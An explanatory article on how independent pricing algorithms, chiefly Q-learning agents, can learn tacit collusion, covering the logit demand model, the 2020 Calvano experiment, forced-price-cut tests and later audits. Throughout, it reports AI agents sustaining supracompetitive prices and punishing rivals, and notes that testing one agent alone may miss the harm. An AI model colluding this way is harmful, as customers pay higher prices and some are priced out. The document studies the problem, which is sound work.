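# Tacit collusion by independent pricing algorithms, and what it shows about harm from many AI systems

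## How rival sellers can reach high prices without an agreement

Algorithmic pricing means using software to set prices. Hotels and airlines have done this for decades, and online marketplaces later brought the practice to ordinary shops. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a count from 2015 in which more than a third of the vendors of some 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their pricing. A pricing agent is a program that sets a seller's prices without a person approving each one, and the seller is its principal.

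Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, imagines two firms that sell identical products, such as two booksellers. Each manager wants a better margin and adopts a program that experiments with prices and keeps the profitable ones. Neither manager understands how the program works or knows that the competitor has just adopted one too. Profits dip slightly for a while. Then prices climb at both firms and settle above their old level, and both managers, pleased, keep the software. Customers now pay more, much as they would if the firms had formed a cartel, even though neither firm proposed anything to the other.

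This case matters beyond economics because people now give AI systems many jobs besides pricing. Each pricing program serves its own owner, while the higher prices are paid by customers, who delegated nothing to either program. Someone who inspected either program alone might find no fault in it.

### Competitive and monopoly prices

The competitive price, or Bertrand-Nash price, is the price at which no seller can raise its current-period profit by changing only its own price. If two firms sell identical goods and have the same unit cost, competition pushes the price down to cost, as *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, explains (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003). But when buyers see differences between the products, a seller can charge more than cost without losing all its customers, so the competitive price can be well above cost.

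The monopoly price is the price that a single owner of all the firms would choose to maximise their combined profit. Any price above the competitive one is called supracompetitive, whatever keeps it there. Harrington gives the example of firms that lobby the government for a price floor. If they succeed, their prices are supracompetitive even though the firms have not colluded over prices.

A small market makes these terms concrete. Calvano and colleagues used it for their 2020 experiment with learning software, and many later researchers have kept it as their test bed. There are two sellers, A and B, and each makes its product for 1 per unit. Every buyer takes one unit from A, or one from B, or nothing. The share of buyers who choose A follows what economists call a logit formula:

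share of A = exp((a − p_A)/μ) / [exp((a − p_A)/μ) + exp((a − p_B)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

Here p_A and p_B are the two prices, and a is the quality of the products, set at 2. The number μ, set at 0.25, measures how different the products seem to buyers. As μ approaches zero, the products become perfect substitutes. The last term represents the option of buying nothing, called the "outside good", and equals 1 with a₀ = 0. Without that option, buyers would have to buy one of the products at any price, and the monopoly price would rise without limit. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) describes this boundary case.

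This formula implies that, at the competitive price, each seller's margin over cost equals μ divided by the share of buyers who do not buy from that seller. When both sellers meet this condition, each serves 47.1 percent of buyers, so the margin is 0.25/0.529 = 0.473 and the price is 1.473. Each earns 0.223 per period, counting all buyers together as 1.

The monopoly price follows the same condition, except that the margin must equal μ divided by the share of customers who buy nothing. A single owner of both products keeps the sale when a customer switches from A to B, and loses it only when the customer leaves the market. The margin is 0.925, the price is 1.925 and the profit is 0.337 for each product. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (Banerjee, 2023) reports the same two prices for this market.

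Each seller would thus earn about 50 percent more if both charged 1.925, but neither can gain by raising its price alone. If A moves to 1.925 while B stays at 1.473, A keeps about 13 percent of the buyers and its profit falls from 0.223 to 0.118. Even if both reach 1.925, each can gain by cutting its price. The most profitable response to a rival at 1.925 is a price of about 1.66, which earns 0.412 for one period and cuts the rival's profit to 0.201.

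| Situation | Price of A | Price of B | Profit of A | Profit of B | Buyers who purchase nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the competitive price | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 5.7% |
| Both at the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 27.0% |
| A undercuts for one period | 1.662 | 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.201 | 16.1% |

### Collusion with and without words

The traditional solution to this problem is explicit collusion, in which sellers communicate, agree on a high price and form a cartel. Harrington mentions an example from the fifteenth century, when representatives of Pope Paul II and King Ferdinand of Naples agreed to restrict competition in the sale of alum.

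Tacit collusion produces a similar result without an agreement. The sellers compete repeatedly, and each expects that if it cuts its price today, the others will charge low prices tomorrow. Ivaldi and colleagues stress that this requires no communication and need not be collusion in the legal sense, since cartel law generally requires an agreement. They would have preferred "tacit coordination" as a legal term, but they keep "tacit collusion" because economists use it.

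In the standard theory, sellers sustain high prices through a reward-punishment scheme, a strategy that keeps prices high while rivals do the same and responds to a price cut with a costly period of low prices. Harrington defines collusion as the use of such a scheme rather than the high prices it produces, and Calvano and colleagues adopt that usage. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes the distinction but uses "algorithmic collusion" for any prices above the competitive level, whatever their cause. Much, though far from all, of the disagreement over what pricing software does comes from this difference in definition.

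The simplest scheme is the grim trigger. A seller charges the high price as long as everyone has done so in every past period. After a single cut by anyone, it charges the competitive price forever. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) attributes the idea to the economist James Friedman. It attributes a more general family of schemes to Dilip Abreu, in which a seller that fails to carry out its part of a punishment triggers a new one.

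A grim trigger deters sellers only if they care enough about later profits. Economists measure how much they care with the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1. One euro of profit in the next period is worth δ euros now. The discount factor can reflect interest, so that δ = 1/(1 + R), where R is the interest rate per period. It can also reflect the chance that the game continues. In the laboratory experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), for example, players faced a 95 percent chance of another round after each one, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.95.

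Now take seller A in the market above, with both prices at 1.925 and B following a grim trigger. If A sticks to the high price, it earns 0.3375 in every period, and the discounted sum of that stream is 0.3375/(1 − δ). If A cuts to 1.66, it earns 0.4117 once and the competitive profit of 0.2229 in every period after that. Sticking is at least as good when

0.3375/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.4117 + δ × 0.2229/(1 − δ)

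Multiplying through by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives

δ ≥ (0.4117 − 0.3375)/(0.4117 − 0.2229) = 0.0742/0.1888 ≈ 0.39

Calvano and colleagues put the threshold at about 40 percent. This is low, because it means A would cut its price only if money earned over 150 percent interest between one pricing decision and the next. With the discount factor of 0.95 that they use in their main experiment, keeping the high price is worth 6.75 and cutting it is worth about 4.65.

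The threshold rises with the number of sellers. For identical products, Ivaldi and colleagues derive a threshold of 1 − 1/n with n firms: one half for two firms, two thirds for three, and three quarters for four. It rises because each firm's share of the collusive profit shrinks as firms join, while a firm that slightly undercuts the rest still takes the whole market. All these figures also assume that rivals notice a price cut before the next period begins. That was often doubtful among human sellers, but it is a fair assumption on a marketplace where a program can fetch every competitor's current price with a simple query.

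A threat works only if carrying it out makes sense when the time comes. The grim trigger meets this condition, because once B has gone back to the competitive price for good, A can do no better than charge it too. But a single mistake then ends the high prices for ever, and shorter punishments can also sustain high prices if they reduce the cutter's profit enough. Harrington illustrates one with two sellers who choose between a low and a high price. Each earns 2 if both price low and 4 if both price high, and a seller who alone prices low earns 6. If one period of low prices follows a cut, the cutter gains 2 today and loses 2 tomorrow, so with these numbers a seller who discounts the future at all should cut. Two periods of low prices deter the cut if δ is above roughly 0.62. In the logit market, a single period at the competitive price is enough if δ is above about 0.65, because the cutter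 gains only 0.074 from the cut and loses 0.115 in the punishment.

None of this is enough to predict what sellers will do. Charging the competitive price in every period is also stable, at any discount factor, and so are many prices in between. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that economists can list the outcomes that could last but can say little about which one a given industry will reach. Human sellers who cannot talk have to guess their way to a common price. It is easy to write a program that follows a reward-punishment scheme, but the hard question, according to Harrington, is whether separate programs can learn such schemes without being programmed to follow them.

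### Who pays for the high price

The logit model also yields a measure of what buyers lose. It is the consumer surplus, the value that buyers get from a purchase over and above what they pay. Small (2005), in *Fundamentals of Economic Demand Modeling*, explains the reasoning: each buyer picks the best of the available options, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials gives the expected value of that best option, and changes in it track changes in consumer surplus so long as the purchase is too small to alter how buyers value money. For this market the surplus per head is

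μ × ln[exp((a − p_A)/μ) + exp((a − p_B)/μ) + 1]

Consumer surplus per buyer is 0.715 at the competitive price and 0.327 at the monopoly price, so buyers lose 0.388 each, more than half of what they had. The two sellers together gain 0.229 of that amount, and the remaining 0.159 is a loss that benefits no one.

Most of the buyers' loss is a transfer to the sellers. The 73 percent who still buy pay 0.452 more each, or 0.330 averaged over the whole population. The sellers' gain is smaller than this because they lose about 0.101 in margin on customers who stop buying. Those customers also lose 0.058 in value, and the two losses add up to the combined net loss of 0.159 for buyers and sellers. The share of people who go without rises from 5.7 to 27 percent, and these people do not appear in any record of prices paid.

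Coordination between sellers does not hurt buyers in every market. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, simulated learning agents that set both a price and a bid for advertising space on a site like Amazon. Advertising costs sellers money, so rivals who coordinate want to spend less on it. When shoppers found searching difficult, the agents settled on low bids and passed on the savings, which brought prices below the competitive level. In Amazon data covering more than 2,000 search terms, Zhao and Berman also found lower prices where searching was difficult and pricing software was widely used. They inferred software use from how sellers' prices moved together, so this evidence is weaker than the simulation. The result is still a reason to check who gains and who loses in each case. The arithmetic above is the usual starting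 point for markets where sellers choose only price.

### Rules, learning agents and language models

Many pricing agents follow a fixed rule that a person wrote, such as matching the cheapest competitor or staying two percent below it. Such rules can produce absurd prices without any learning or scheme. In a 2017 speech, Margrethe Vestager, then the European competition commissioner, described two sellers of a biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*. One seller's program roughly matched the other's price, while the other's program always charged 27 percent more than the first. Together, the two rules raised the price to 23 million dollars a copy before somebody noticed. A person can also write a fixed rule that works as a reward-punishment scheme. In either case, an investigator can read the rule and ask its author what it was for.

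Harrington divides a learning agent into a pricing rule, which picks a price for each situation, and a learning algorithm, which keeps changing the rule according to the profit it brings in. The owner chooses the goal and the type of algorithm but may be unable to predict the prices beforehand or explain them afterwards. Most of the research concerns Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error the long-run value of each action in each situation. Other studies use bandit algorithms, which in their basic form keep a running score for each price and ignore what rivals did before, or deep neural networks, as Banerjee does. Learning programs in commerce are often much simpler than modern AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025). *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* finds no evidence that Q-learning is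 especially widespread among real sellers. Once an owner switches off the learning and the random experiments, the agent follows a frozen policy, which is a fixed rule that no person wrote.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the newest kind of pricing agent. The seller describes the business in plain language, supplies recent prices and sales, and asks for the next price. The model may never have practised in that market, so its approach to competition comes from its training and the wording of the seller's instruction. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) compares language models with Q-learning and bandit sellers under the same kind of logit demand. The comparison matters because a Q-learner typically needs hundreds of thousands of simulated periods to settle on a price, while a language model can give a plausible one on the first day.

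## The 2020 experiment with Q-learning sellers

Calvano and colleagues used simulation to study Harrington's question. They placed two Q-learning agents in the logit market described above and programmed each to maximise its own discounted profit. The agents could not send each other messages and were not told to cooperate. Earlier simulations had already produced high prices, but their designers had studied the prices much more than the strategies behind them. Calvano and colleagues wanted to know why neither agent undercut the other.

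The 2020 experiment used Q-learning because the algorithm has few parameters, each with a clear economic meaning, and because it shares its basic design with the programs that mastered Go and chess.

### How a Q-learning agent picks a price

A Q-learning agent keeps a table. Each row stands for a state, which here is the pair of prices that A and B charged in the last period, and each column stands for a price the agent could charge now. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted profit from charging price a in state s and then picking the best-looking price in every later period. After each period the agent revises a single entry:

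new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit the agent has just earned, and s′ is the state it has moved to. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the largest entry in the row for s′, where a′ ranges over all available prices. The discount factor δ is 0.95, as before. The learning rate α is the weight given to the new information, from 0, where the old entry never changes, to 1, where the new estimate replaces it completely.

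Suppose both sellers charged 1.78 last period, and A now charges 1.62 while B stays at 1.78. By the logit formula, A earns 0.354, compared with the 0.322 it would have earned at 1.78. Suppose also that A's entry for this move was 6.40 and that the largest entry in the row for the new state is 6.17. With α = 0.15, the term in square brackets is 0.354 + 0.95 × 6.17 = 6.216, and the entry becomes 0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × 6.216 = 6.372.

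The entry has fallen even though the price cut brought in more money, because the state after the cut is worth less. If B regularly responds with low prices, further updates push the entry towards 6.22. A will then stop undercutting, because it is worth more for both sellers to keep charging 1.78 forever, which gives A 0.3223/(1 − 0.95) = 6.45. The formula has no term for B's strategy, so B's response affects A's table only through the profits that A earns afterwards.

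An agent that always picked the highest entry might settle on a mediocre price and never try the others. Each agent therefore charges a random price with probability

ε = exp(−βt)

where t is the number of periods played so far and β sets how fast the experiments die out. With β at four millionths, the value in the main experiment, the first price is random for certain. The chance of a random price is still 67 percent after 100,000 periods, and it falls to 14 percent after 500,000 and 2 percent after a million. Random experiments alone then take the agent to each cell of its table about 20 times, which leaves the starting value with less than 4 percent of the weight. The fading of experiments lets prices settle, but at a cost that *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) points out: an agent that has stopped experimenting adapts poorly when demand or its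 rivals change.

Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning finds the best policy for a single learner in a stable environment, provided the learner explores enough. The proof requires that the same price in the same state always lead to the same distribution of profits and next states. A rival that is also learning violates this condition. While B is still choosing at random, A can undercut without losing profit later, because B's next price doesn't depend on A's. Once B's table prescribes a low price after a cut, what A learned earlier about undercutting is wrong, and B has the same problem with A. No theorem guarantees that the two tables will stop changing, or that each final policy will be a good response to the other, so Calvano and colleagues could only run the simulation and check both points afterwards.

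### The design

Each agent chose among 15 equally spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97, a range that starts just below the competitive price and ends just above the monopoly price. Both agents chose at the same time and could see only the previous period's prices. There were therefore 15 × 15 = 225 possible states, and with 15 prices to choose from in each state, each agent's table had 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells.

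A session ended once neither agent's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 states for 100,000 periods in a row. Nearly all sessions reached that point. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of 100 learning rates and 100 values of β, or ten million sessions in all. They examined one representative combination (α = 0.15, β = 0.000004) in detail.

The agents' tables started with some information about the market, although the agents are often described as knowing nothing about it. The experimenters used the demand formula to fill each table with the profits an agent would earn against a rival that prices at random. With other starting values, such as the profits against a rival that charges the competitive price, the agents still earned well over 70 percent of the possible profit gain.

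Sessions took between 400,000 and several million periods, or years of trading if each period lasted a few minutes. *Artificial Collusion*, published in Management Science, argues that learning this slow is irrelevant to a firm. However, *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports much faster learning in some runs with a more advanced algorithm.

### How far profits rose

The main measure is the profit gain:

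Δ = (average profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Across the whole range of learning rates and values of β, Δ was between 70 and 90 percent. In the representative setting it was 85 percent, so each seller earned about 0.32 per period, compared with 0.223 under competition.

Prices rose less than this figure may suggest. When both agents settled on the same constant price, the most common one was 1.78, which is two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. That price yields a profit gain of 87 percent, because profit changes little near its peak. A score computed from prices will therefore be lower than one computed from profits for the same behaviour. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents, report an average collusion index of 0.67, the same as the index for a price of 1.78. When both sellers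 charge 1.78, each buyer's consumer surplus is 0.443, down from 0.715 at the competitive price. This loss is about 70 percent of what buyers would lose at the monopoly price.

Calvano and colleagues then changed one feature of the market at a time:

| Change to the market | Profit gain Δ |
|---|---|
| None (two identical sellers) | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's unit cost cut from 1 to 0.5 | 76% |
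| One seller's unit cost cut from 1 to 0.25 | 71% |
| Small random shifts in demand, unseen by the sellers | 80% |
| Larger random shifts in demand | 70% |
| Identical products | over 77% |
| 100 possible prices | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | under 60% |

The figures for three and four sellers probably understate how much such agents can collude. A third seller enlarges each table from 3,375 cells to about 50,000, and a fourth to more than 750,000, but the experimenters kept the same exploration schedule. When they allowed more exploration with three sellers, Δ came close to 75 percent. For comparison, they cite a 2013 survey of laboratory markets with human sellers, which found tacit collusion often with two sellers, rarely with three and almost never with four or more. In some other experiments, three or four people coordinated about as well as the software did.

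Economists usually expect unequal costs to hinder collusion, since sellers must settle how to divide the profit as well as how high to price. The agents still colluded fairly well. Maximising joint profit would require the low-cost seller to take over much of the high-cost seller's business, which the high-cost seller would have no reason to accept without a payment. In the simulations the high-cost seller received a disproportionate share of the gain, and part of the drop in Δ reflects the joint profit lost through this division. Random entry and exit weakened collusion the most. Punishments were mild in those simulations, and a price cut would have been profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases.

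The high profits could be an accident if the agents had simply failed to learn that undercutting was profitable. Calvano and colleagues tested this by computing each agent's best response to the other's final policy. In about half of the representative sessions, both agents were playing a best response at the prices they had settled on. Across all sessions, an agent's discounted profit was on average 0.2 percent below what a best response would have earned, so even a clever opponent could have gained little by playing differently. The agents did worse in states that the settled prices never reach, and their policies were almost never best responses in every one of the 225 states.

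They also removed the conditions that collusion needs. When they reduced the discount factor to 0.35, which is too low for a grim trigger to sustain the monopoly price, Δ fell to 16 percent. As much as 12 points of that could come from the price grid, which does not contain the exact competitive price. Below 0.35, Δ rose slightly, which theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect a side effect of the learning formula, in which a lower discount factor also gives new information more weight. Agents with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish rivals, also earned only modest gains. So the same learning method produced roughly competitive prices when competition was the only equilibrium.

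### The forced price cut

The best-known part of the study tests for punishment. Once both agents had settled, the experimenters forced A for one period to charge the price that would earn it the most against B's current price. B followed its frozen policy throughout, and A returned to its own in the next period.

In sessions that had settled at 1.78, B responded by cutting its price to about 1.54 on average, 13 percent lower, whether A's forced cut had been large or small. A's own policy also set a low price in that period, raising it to about 1.56 after a forced cut to 1.43 and lowering it to about 1.55 after a forced cut to 1.74. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods.

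The logit formula shows why the price cut is unprofitable. By cutting its price from 1.78, A can gain about 0.03 in that period. In the next period, with both prices near 1.55, it earns about 0.25 instead of 0.32, a loss more than twice the gain. Its profit then stays low for several more periods. Calvano and colleagues found that the cut reduced A's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable in over 95 percent of cases.

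These punishments differ from the textbook ones. The grim trigger never appeared, since random experiments would soon have set it off and left both sellers stuck at low prices. The learned punishments are temporary and milder than they could be, with prices staying well above the competitive level. In 92 percent of sessions, the agents returned to their usual prices whichever of the 225 states they started from.

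Calvano and colleagues call this "genuine tacit collusion", and their evidence goes beyond B's response. If the prices were simply drifting back to their resting point after a disturbance, they should have risen from 1.74 to 1.78. Instead, both fell by about another 0.2 before recovering, which is hard to explain except as punishment. Across the settings of α and β, the size of B's price cut was also strongly correlated with the profit gain (0.76). Together with the low prices set by forgetful and short-sighted agents, this suggested to them that the threat of retaliation was keeping prices high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the response to the forced cut but question how to interpret it.

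### Quantity-setters and sellers who take turns

The argument over mistakes and punishments goes back to Waltman and Kaymak's *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (2008). Their firms chose how much to produce, and the market price was 40 minus total output, with a unit cost of 4. Two competing firms would earn 288 between them and a monopolist 324. The detailed results, which also appear in Waltman's *Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for Modeling Bounded Rationality* (2011), show joint profits of 318 for far-sighted agents with memory and 315 for agents without memory, at the same learning rate. These are 83 and 74 percent on the Δ scale. With six firms, the agents without memory did slightly better than the others.

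Waltman and Kaymak called any joint profit above the competitive level collusive. They also explained how collusion can arise without threats, and proved this for two firms that choose between a high and a low output. One firm's experiment can end a period of low output, while ending a period of high output usually takes experiments by both firms at once. The firms therefore mostly compete when the chance of an experiment is fixed. But Waltman and Kaymak's agents experiment less when one option looks much better than the other, and the gap between the options is more than twice as large at low output as at high output. This makes two simultaneous experiments at high output more likely than one at low output, so the firms spend most of their time restricting output.

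Calvano and colleagues thought such results might reflect a failure to learn the best strategy. They add that output fell even further when the agents had no memory. Waltman's tables show this for four or five firms, but with two firms the far-sighted agents with memory restricted output more than agents without it.

Klein (2020), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, changed the timing so that sellers take turns setting prices, because two programs are unlikely to update at exactly the same instant. Each price lasts two periods. The products are identical and production is free. A seller needs to see only the rival's current price, and there are seven possible prices between 0 and 1, so the table shrinks to 49 cells.

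Competition is harder to define in this game. Klein's benchmark is a cycle in which the sellers undercut each other step by step until one of them raises its price sharply. Each seller earns a profit of 0.061 per period in this cycle, compared with 0.125 under monopoly. In 667 of 1,000 runs, profits ended above this benchmark and each agent was playing a best response to the other. Of those 667 runs, 241 reached the monopoly price. When Klein forced one seller to cut its price in those 241 runs, a price war followed that left that seller worse off, and after a few periods the price jumped back to the monopoly level.

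With 25 possible prices, these stable outcomes almost disappeared. The agents fell into cycles of small price cuts followed by a sudden rise. The same agent always raised its price first, at a cost to itself, and the other took advantage. Average profits stayed above the benchmark, so buyers still paid more. But in most of these runs one agent could have earned more by behaving differently, so economists who reserve the word "collusion" for equilibria would not use it here.

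It remains unclear which timing is more realistic. Calvano and colleagues object that software can change a price at any moment, so a two-period commitment is artificial and may itself help sellers coordinate. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) varied the timing and found that irregular updates did little to lower prices as long as each agent could see its rival's current price. Irregular updates disrupted coordination when agents saw only an average of their rival's recent prices.

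### Changing demand and costs

In the 2020 experiment, the demand shifts were random, brief and invisible to the sellers. Real sellers also face changes in cost, and they often know when demand is strong. Ballestero (2021), in *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence*, let production costs fluctuate in a version of Klein's market and still found prices above the competitive level. According to *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), Calvano's group found in 2021 that tacit collusion emerged even when the agents could neither observe the demand shocks nor monitor their rivals perfectly.

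In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Ye (2025) gave the agents more information by letting two sellers of an identical product see whether demand was high or low before setting a price. The monopoly price is 5 in a boom and 3 in a slump, and production costs nothing. Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner analysed this situation in 1986. Undercutting is most tempting in a boom because there are more sales to capture, while the punishment comes in later periods, which may not be booms. Patient sellers can still charge more in booms, but less patient ones must lower their boom price, sometimes below the slump price, to remove the temptation.

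Ye's agents learned both patterns. With δ at 0.96, about four fifths of the sessions ended with higher prices in booms, averaging 3.13 compared with 2.14 in slumps. With δ at 0.66, 60 percent ended with lower prices in booms, averaging 0.77 compared with 1.44 in slumps. The agents matched the theory in direction more than in degree, since at 0.66 sellers using grim triggers could sustain the full monopoly price in both booms and slumps.

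When demand varied, the patient agents earned 72 percent of the monopoly profit, down from 85 percent when Ye trained them with fixed demand, because one seller sometimes undercut the other while both were adjusting to the changes. The less patient agents earned 33 percent, up from 27 percent with fixed demand. Ye also ran the agents without any record of past prices. At low δ, every session then ended at the competitive level, as the theory of punishment implies, but at high δ the agents could still sustain higher prices in booms.

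## Later tests of the Q-learning result

The 2020 experiment was alarming because the agents seemed to keep prices high through the threat of punishment, as members of a cartel do, and because real sellers might adopt similar software. Later researchers questioned whether the low prices that follow a forced price cut by one agent are a punishment. They also questioned whether agents that need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn could be useful to a firm.

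The most detailed work on punishment is the 2026 audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents for two million periods each and studied the frozen policies. When they forced one agent to cut its price, the other agent's price fell in 1,013 pairs. In 98 percent of pairs, both prices then returned to their earlier levels, after about five periods on average. The pattern from 2020 is therefore well supported, but its cause is disputed.

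### The response to a price rise

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, noticed that the agents also start a price war when a rival raises its price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same in their audit. When they forced one agent up to the monopoly price for one period, the other agent cut its price from about 1.78 to about 1.51 in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, and prices then recovered as they do after a price cut.

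Punishing a rival's price rise is odd behaviour for a cartel member, because the rise increases the member's own profit. Under the logit formula, if A raises its price from 1.78 to 1.925 while B keeps its price unchanged, B's profit for that period rises from 0.322 to 0.395. Epivent and Lambin also found agents that settled on outcomes worse for them than competition and then punished departures from those outcomes. They grant that such behaviour can be part of an equilibrium. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), who ran the 2020 experiment, made the same point in their reply, *Algorithmic collusion*, noting that a grim trigger also responds to any departure from the usual price, including an increase. They still find it puzzling that agents would learn this by trial and error.

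Lopes de Moraes and De Losso offer a simpler explanation for why prices return after a disturbance. Once both agents' policies are frozen, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair, so prices must eventually settle or repeat. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of agents, all 225 starting points led to the same long-run outcome, so prices in those markets will return after any disturbance. Even tables filled with random numbers brought prices back in 70 percent of trials, though they took 14 periods on average, compared with five for the trained agents.

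The return to high prices is therefore weak evidence of punishment, but it isn't evidence against punishment either. In a market with only a high and a low price, sellers can follow a rule called win-stay, lose-shift, which means charging the high price if both sellers charged the same price last time and the low price otherwise. After one seller cuts its price, both charge the low price once and then go back to the high one. This is a proper reward-punishment scheme, and it too leads back to high prices from every starting point. According to *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful Q-learning agents in a simplified market learn this rule. So Q-learning can produce real punishment in a small market. Finding out whether it did so in the larger one requires checking whether undercutting is profitable.

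### Why a single cut fails and a planned one pays

In the 2020 test, one algorithm, A, cuts its price for one period and then goes back to its old policy. The audit confirmed that this cut loses money in 92 percent of pairs. On average, A gained 0.035 in the first period and lost 0.208 afterwards, in discounted terms.

But a competitor that wanted to exploit B would study how B responds and choose every later price accordingly, rather than go back to its old policy. Since B's policy is a fixed table, a computer can find the best such plan exactly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed this plan for all 2,048 agents and found that it raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. Both agents were already doing as well as they could in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

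An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78. A cuts its price to 1.62, and B responds with 1.54 in the next period. If A follows its old policy, it also charges a low price in that period, and both sellers take several periods to raise their prices back to 1.78. But suppose B's table tells it to charge 1.85 after a period in which B charged 1.54 and A charged 1.97, and also after a period in which B charged 1.85 and A charged 1.66. A can then respond to B's 1.54 by charging 1.97, earn little for that one period, and undercut B's 1.85 with 1.66 in every later period.

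| What A does | Profit in period 1 | Profit in period 2 | Profit in later periods | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1.78 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 6.45 |
| Cuts once, then follows its old policy | 0.354 | about 0.25 | climbs back to 0.322 | about 6.2 |
| Cuts to 1.62, charges 1.97 once, then 1.66 forever | 0.354 | 0.130 | 0.383 | 7.39 |

The plan earns about 15 percent more than staying at 1.78. Real tables are likely to have similar weak spots because the agents seldom visit most of the 225 states once they experiment less, so bad entries there tend to go uncorrected.

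The audit's figure is hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper, in which the average agent fell only 0.2 percent short of a best response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check tested only for improvements in a single period, starting from the settled prices. Calvano and colleagues describe the check ambiguously. They refer to best responses to the rival's final policy, but they get the underlying values from a system of linear equations, which normally means holding the agent's own later prices fixed. A single-period check would miss a plan like the one above, which raises profit only after prices have moved through unusual levels. If that is the check they used, Calvano and colleagues were too confident that a clever opponent could gain little.

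Differences in training explain part of the gap. Most pairs in the audit trained for a fixed time, with the market reset to random prices every 10,000 periods. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also trained five pairs until their policies stopped changing, without resets, as in the 2020 study. For these pairs, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4 percent. That is still large, but five pairs is a small sample, and we would learn more from a bigger one trained this way than from further argument about the 2020 method.

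Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel had already warned against relying on the forced price cut as a test. *Artificial Collusion* reduces the market to two prices, 1.473 and 1.925, which leaves each seller with only 16 possible policies, so every pair can be checked. In one pair, a cut by A sets off one period of low prices and loses A money, just as in the 2020 test. But B can undercut A in every period without a response and earn 9 percent more. Someone who tested only A's cut would conclude that the policies punish price cuts, although they are not an equilibrium.

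They also ran 1,000 simulations of this small market. In about 43 percent, both agents ended up using a punishing strategy that was an equilibrium, and this was nearly always win-stay, lose-shift. But both agents charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, so punishment in equilibrium cannot explain all the high prices.

### Agents with new partners

An agent that had learned a general strategy for collusion should be able to use it with a new partner. Calvano and colleagues tested this in 2020 by pairing trained agents from different sessions. They switched off the agents' random experiments but let them keep learning. The profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then rose again as the agents adapted. The agents settled in less than a tenth of the time they had originally taken, at a somewhat lower profit than before.

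Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, ran the test with learning switched off and 20 possible prices. Agents from sessions that differed only in their random numbers returned to competitive prices on average. Eschenbaum and colleagues call this overfitting, meaning that the agents had adapted too closely to their training conditions. Collusion became robust when each agent could see only its own last price. Such an agent cannot see a rival's price cut, so the threat of retaliation is unlikely to explain the robustness.

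The audit repeated the test on a larger scale. Across 2,000 random matches between frozen agents from different runs, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. Each agent's responses worked only in combination with those of its old partner. Different price levels don't explain the drop, because the index fell just as far when both agents had previously settled on the same price.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then gave the agents a cooperative partner that charged a high price and followed a grim trigger, so undercutting it once would end the cooperation for good. Within four periods, 77 percent of the agents had undercut it. The agents had never faced a grim trigger and could no longer learn, so the result mostly confirms that their policies don't work outside the original pair. It doesn't show how they treat the partner they trained with.

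The rematches bear on whether inspecting pricing software can reveal that it is harmful. Against nine simple test opponents, the audited agents had an average collusion index of only 0.155. A regulator who tested one of these agents in a laboratory would probably have judged it competitive, even though the original pair's customers paid two thirds of the possible markup over the competitive price.

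### Genuine and spurious collusion

The best evidence that the agents punish price cuts comes from varying what they can remember and how much weight they give future profits. Calvano and colleagues (2023) distinguish genuine collusion, in which sellers avoid price cuts because rivals would retaliate, from spurious collusion, in which sellers miss a chance to earn more. The researchers compared two ways of exploring, using two sellers of an identical product that costs 1 to make and is worth 2 to buyers.

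One method was the random experimentation used in the 2020 study. The other, called optimistic initialisation, starts every estimate in the Q-table far too high. Any price an agent tries then does worse than estimated, so the agent tries others until the estimates fall to realistic levels.

With random experiments, agents without memory almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Agents with memory also priced competitively when they gave future profits little weight, but earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit when they gave them a lot. The 2020 agents had shown the same pattern. With optimistic initialisation, prices stayed high even for agents that had no memory or gave future profits hardly any weight, a result Calvano and colleagues classify as spurious.

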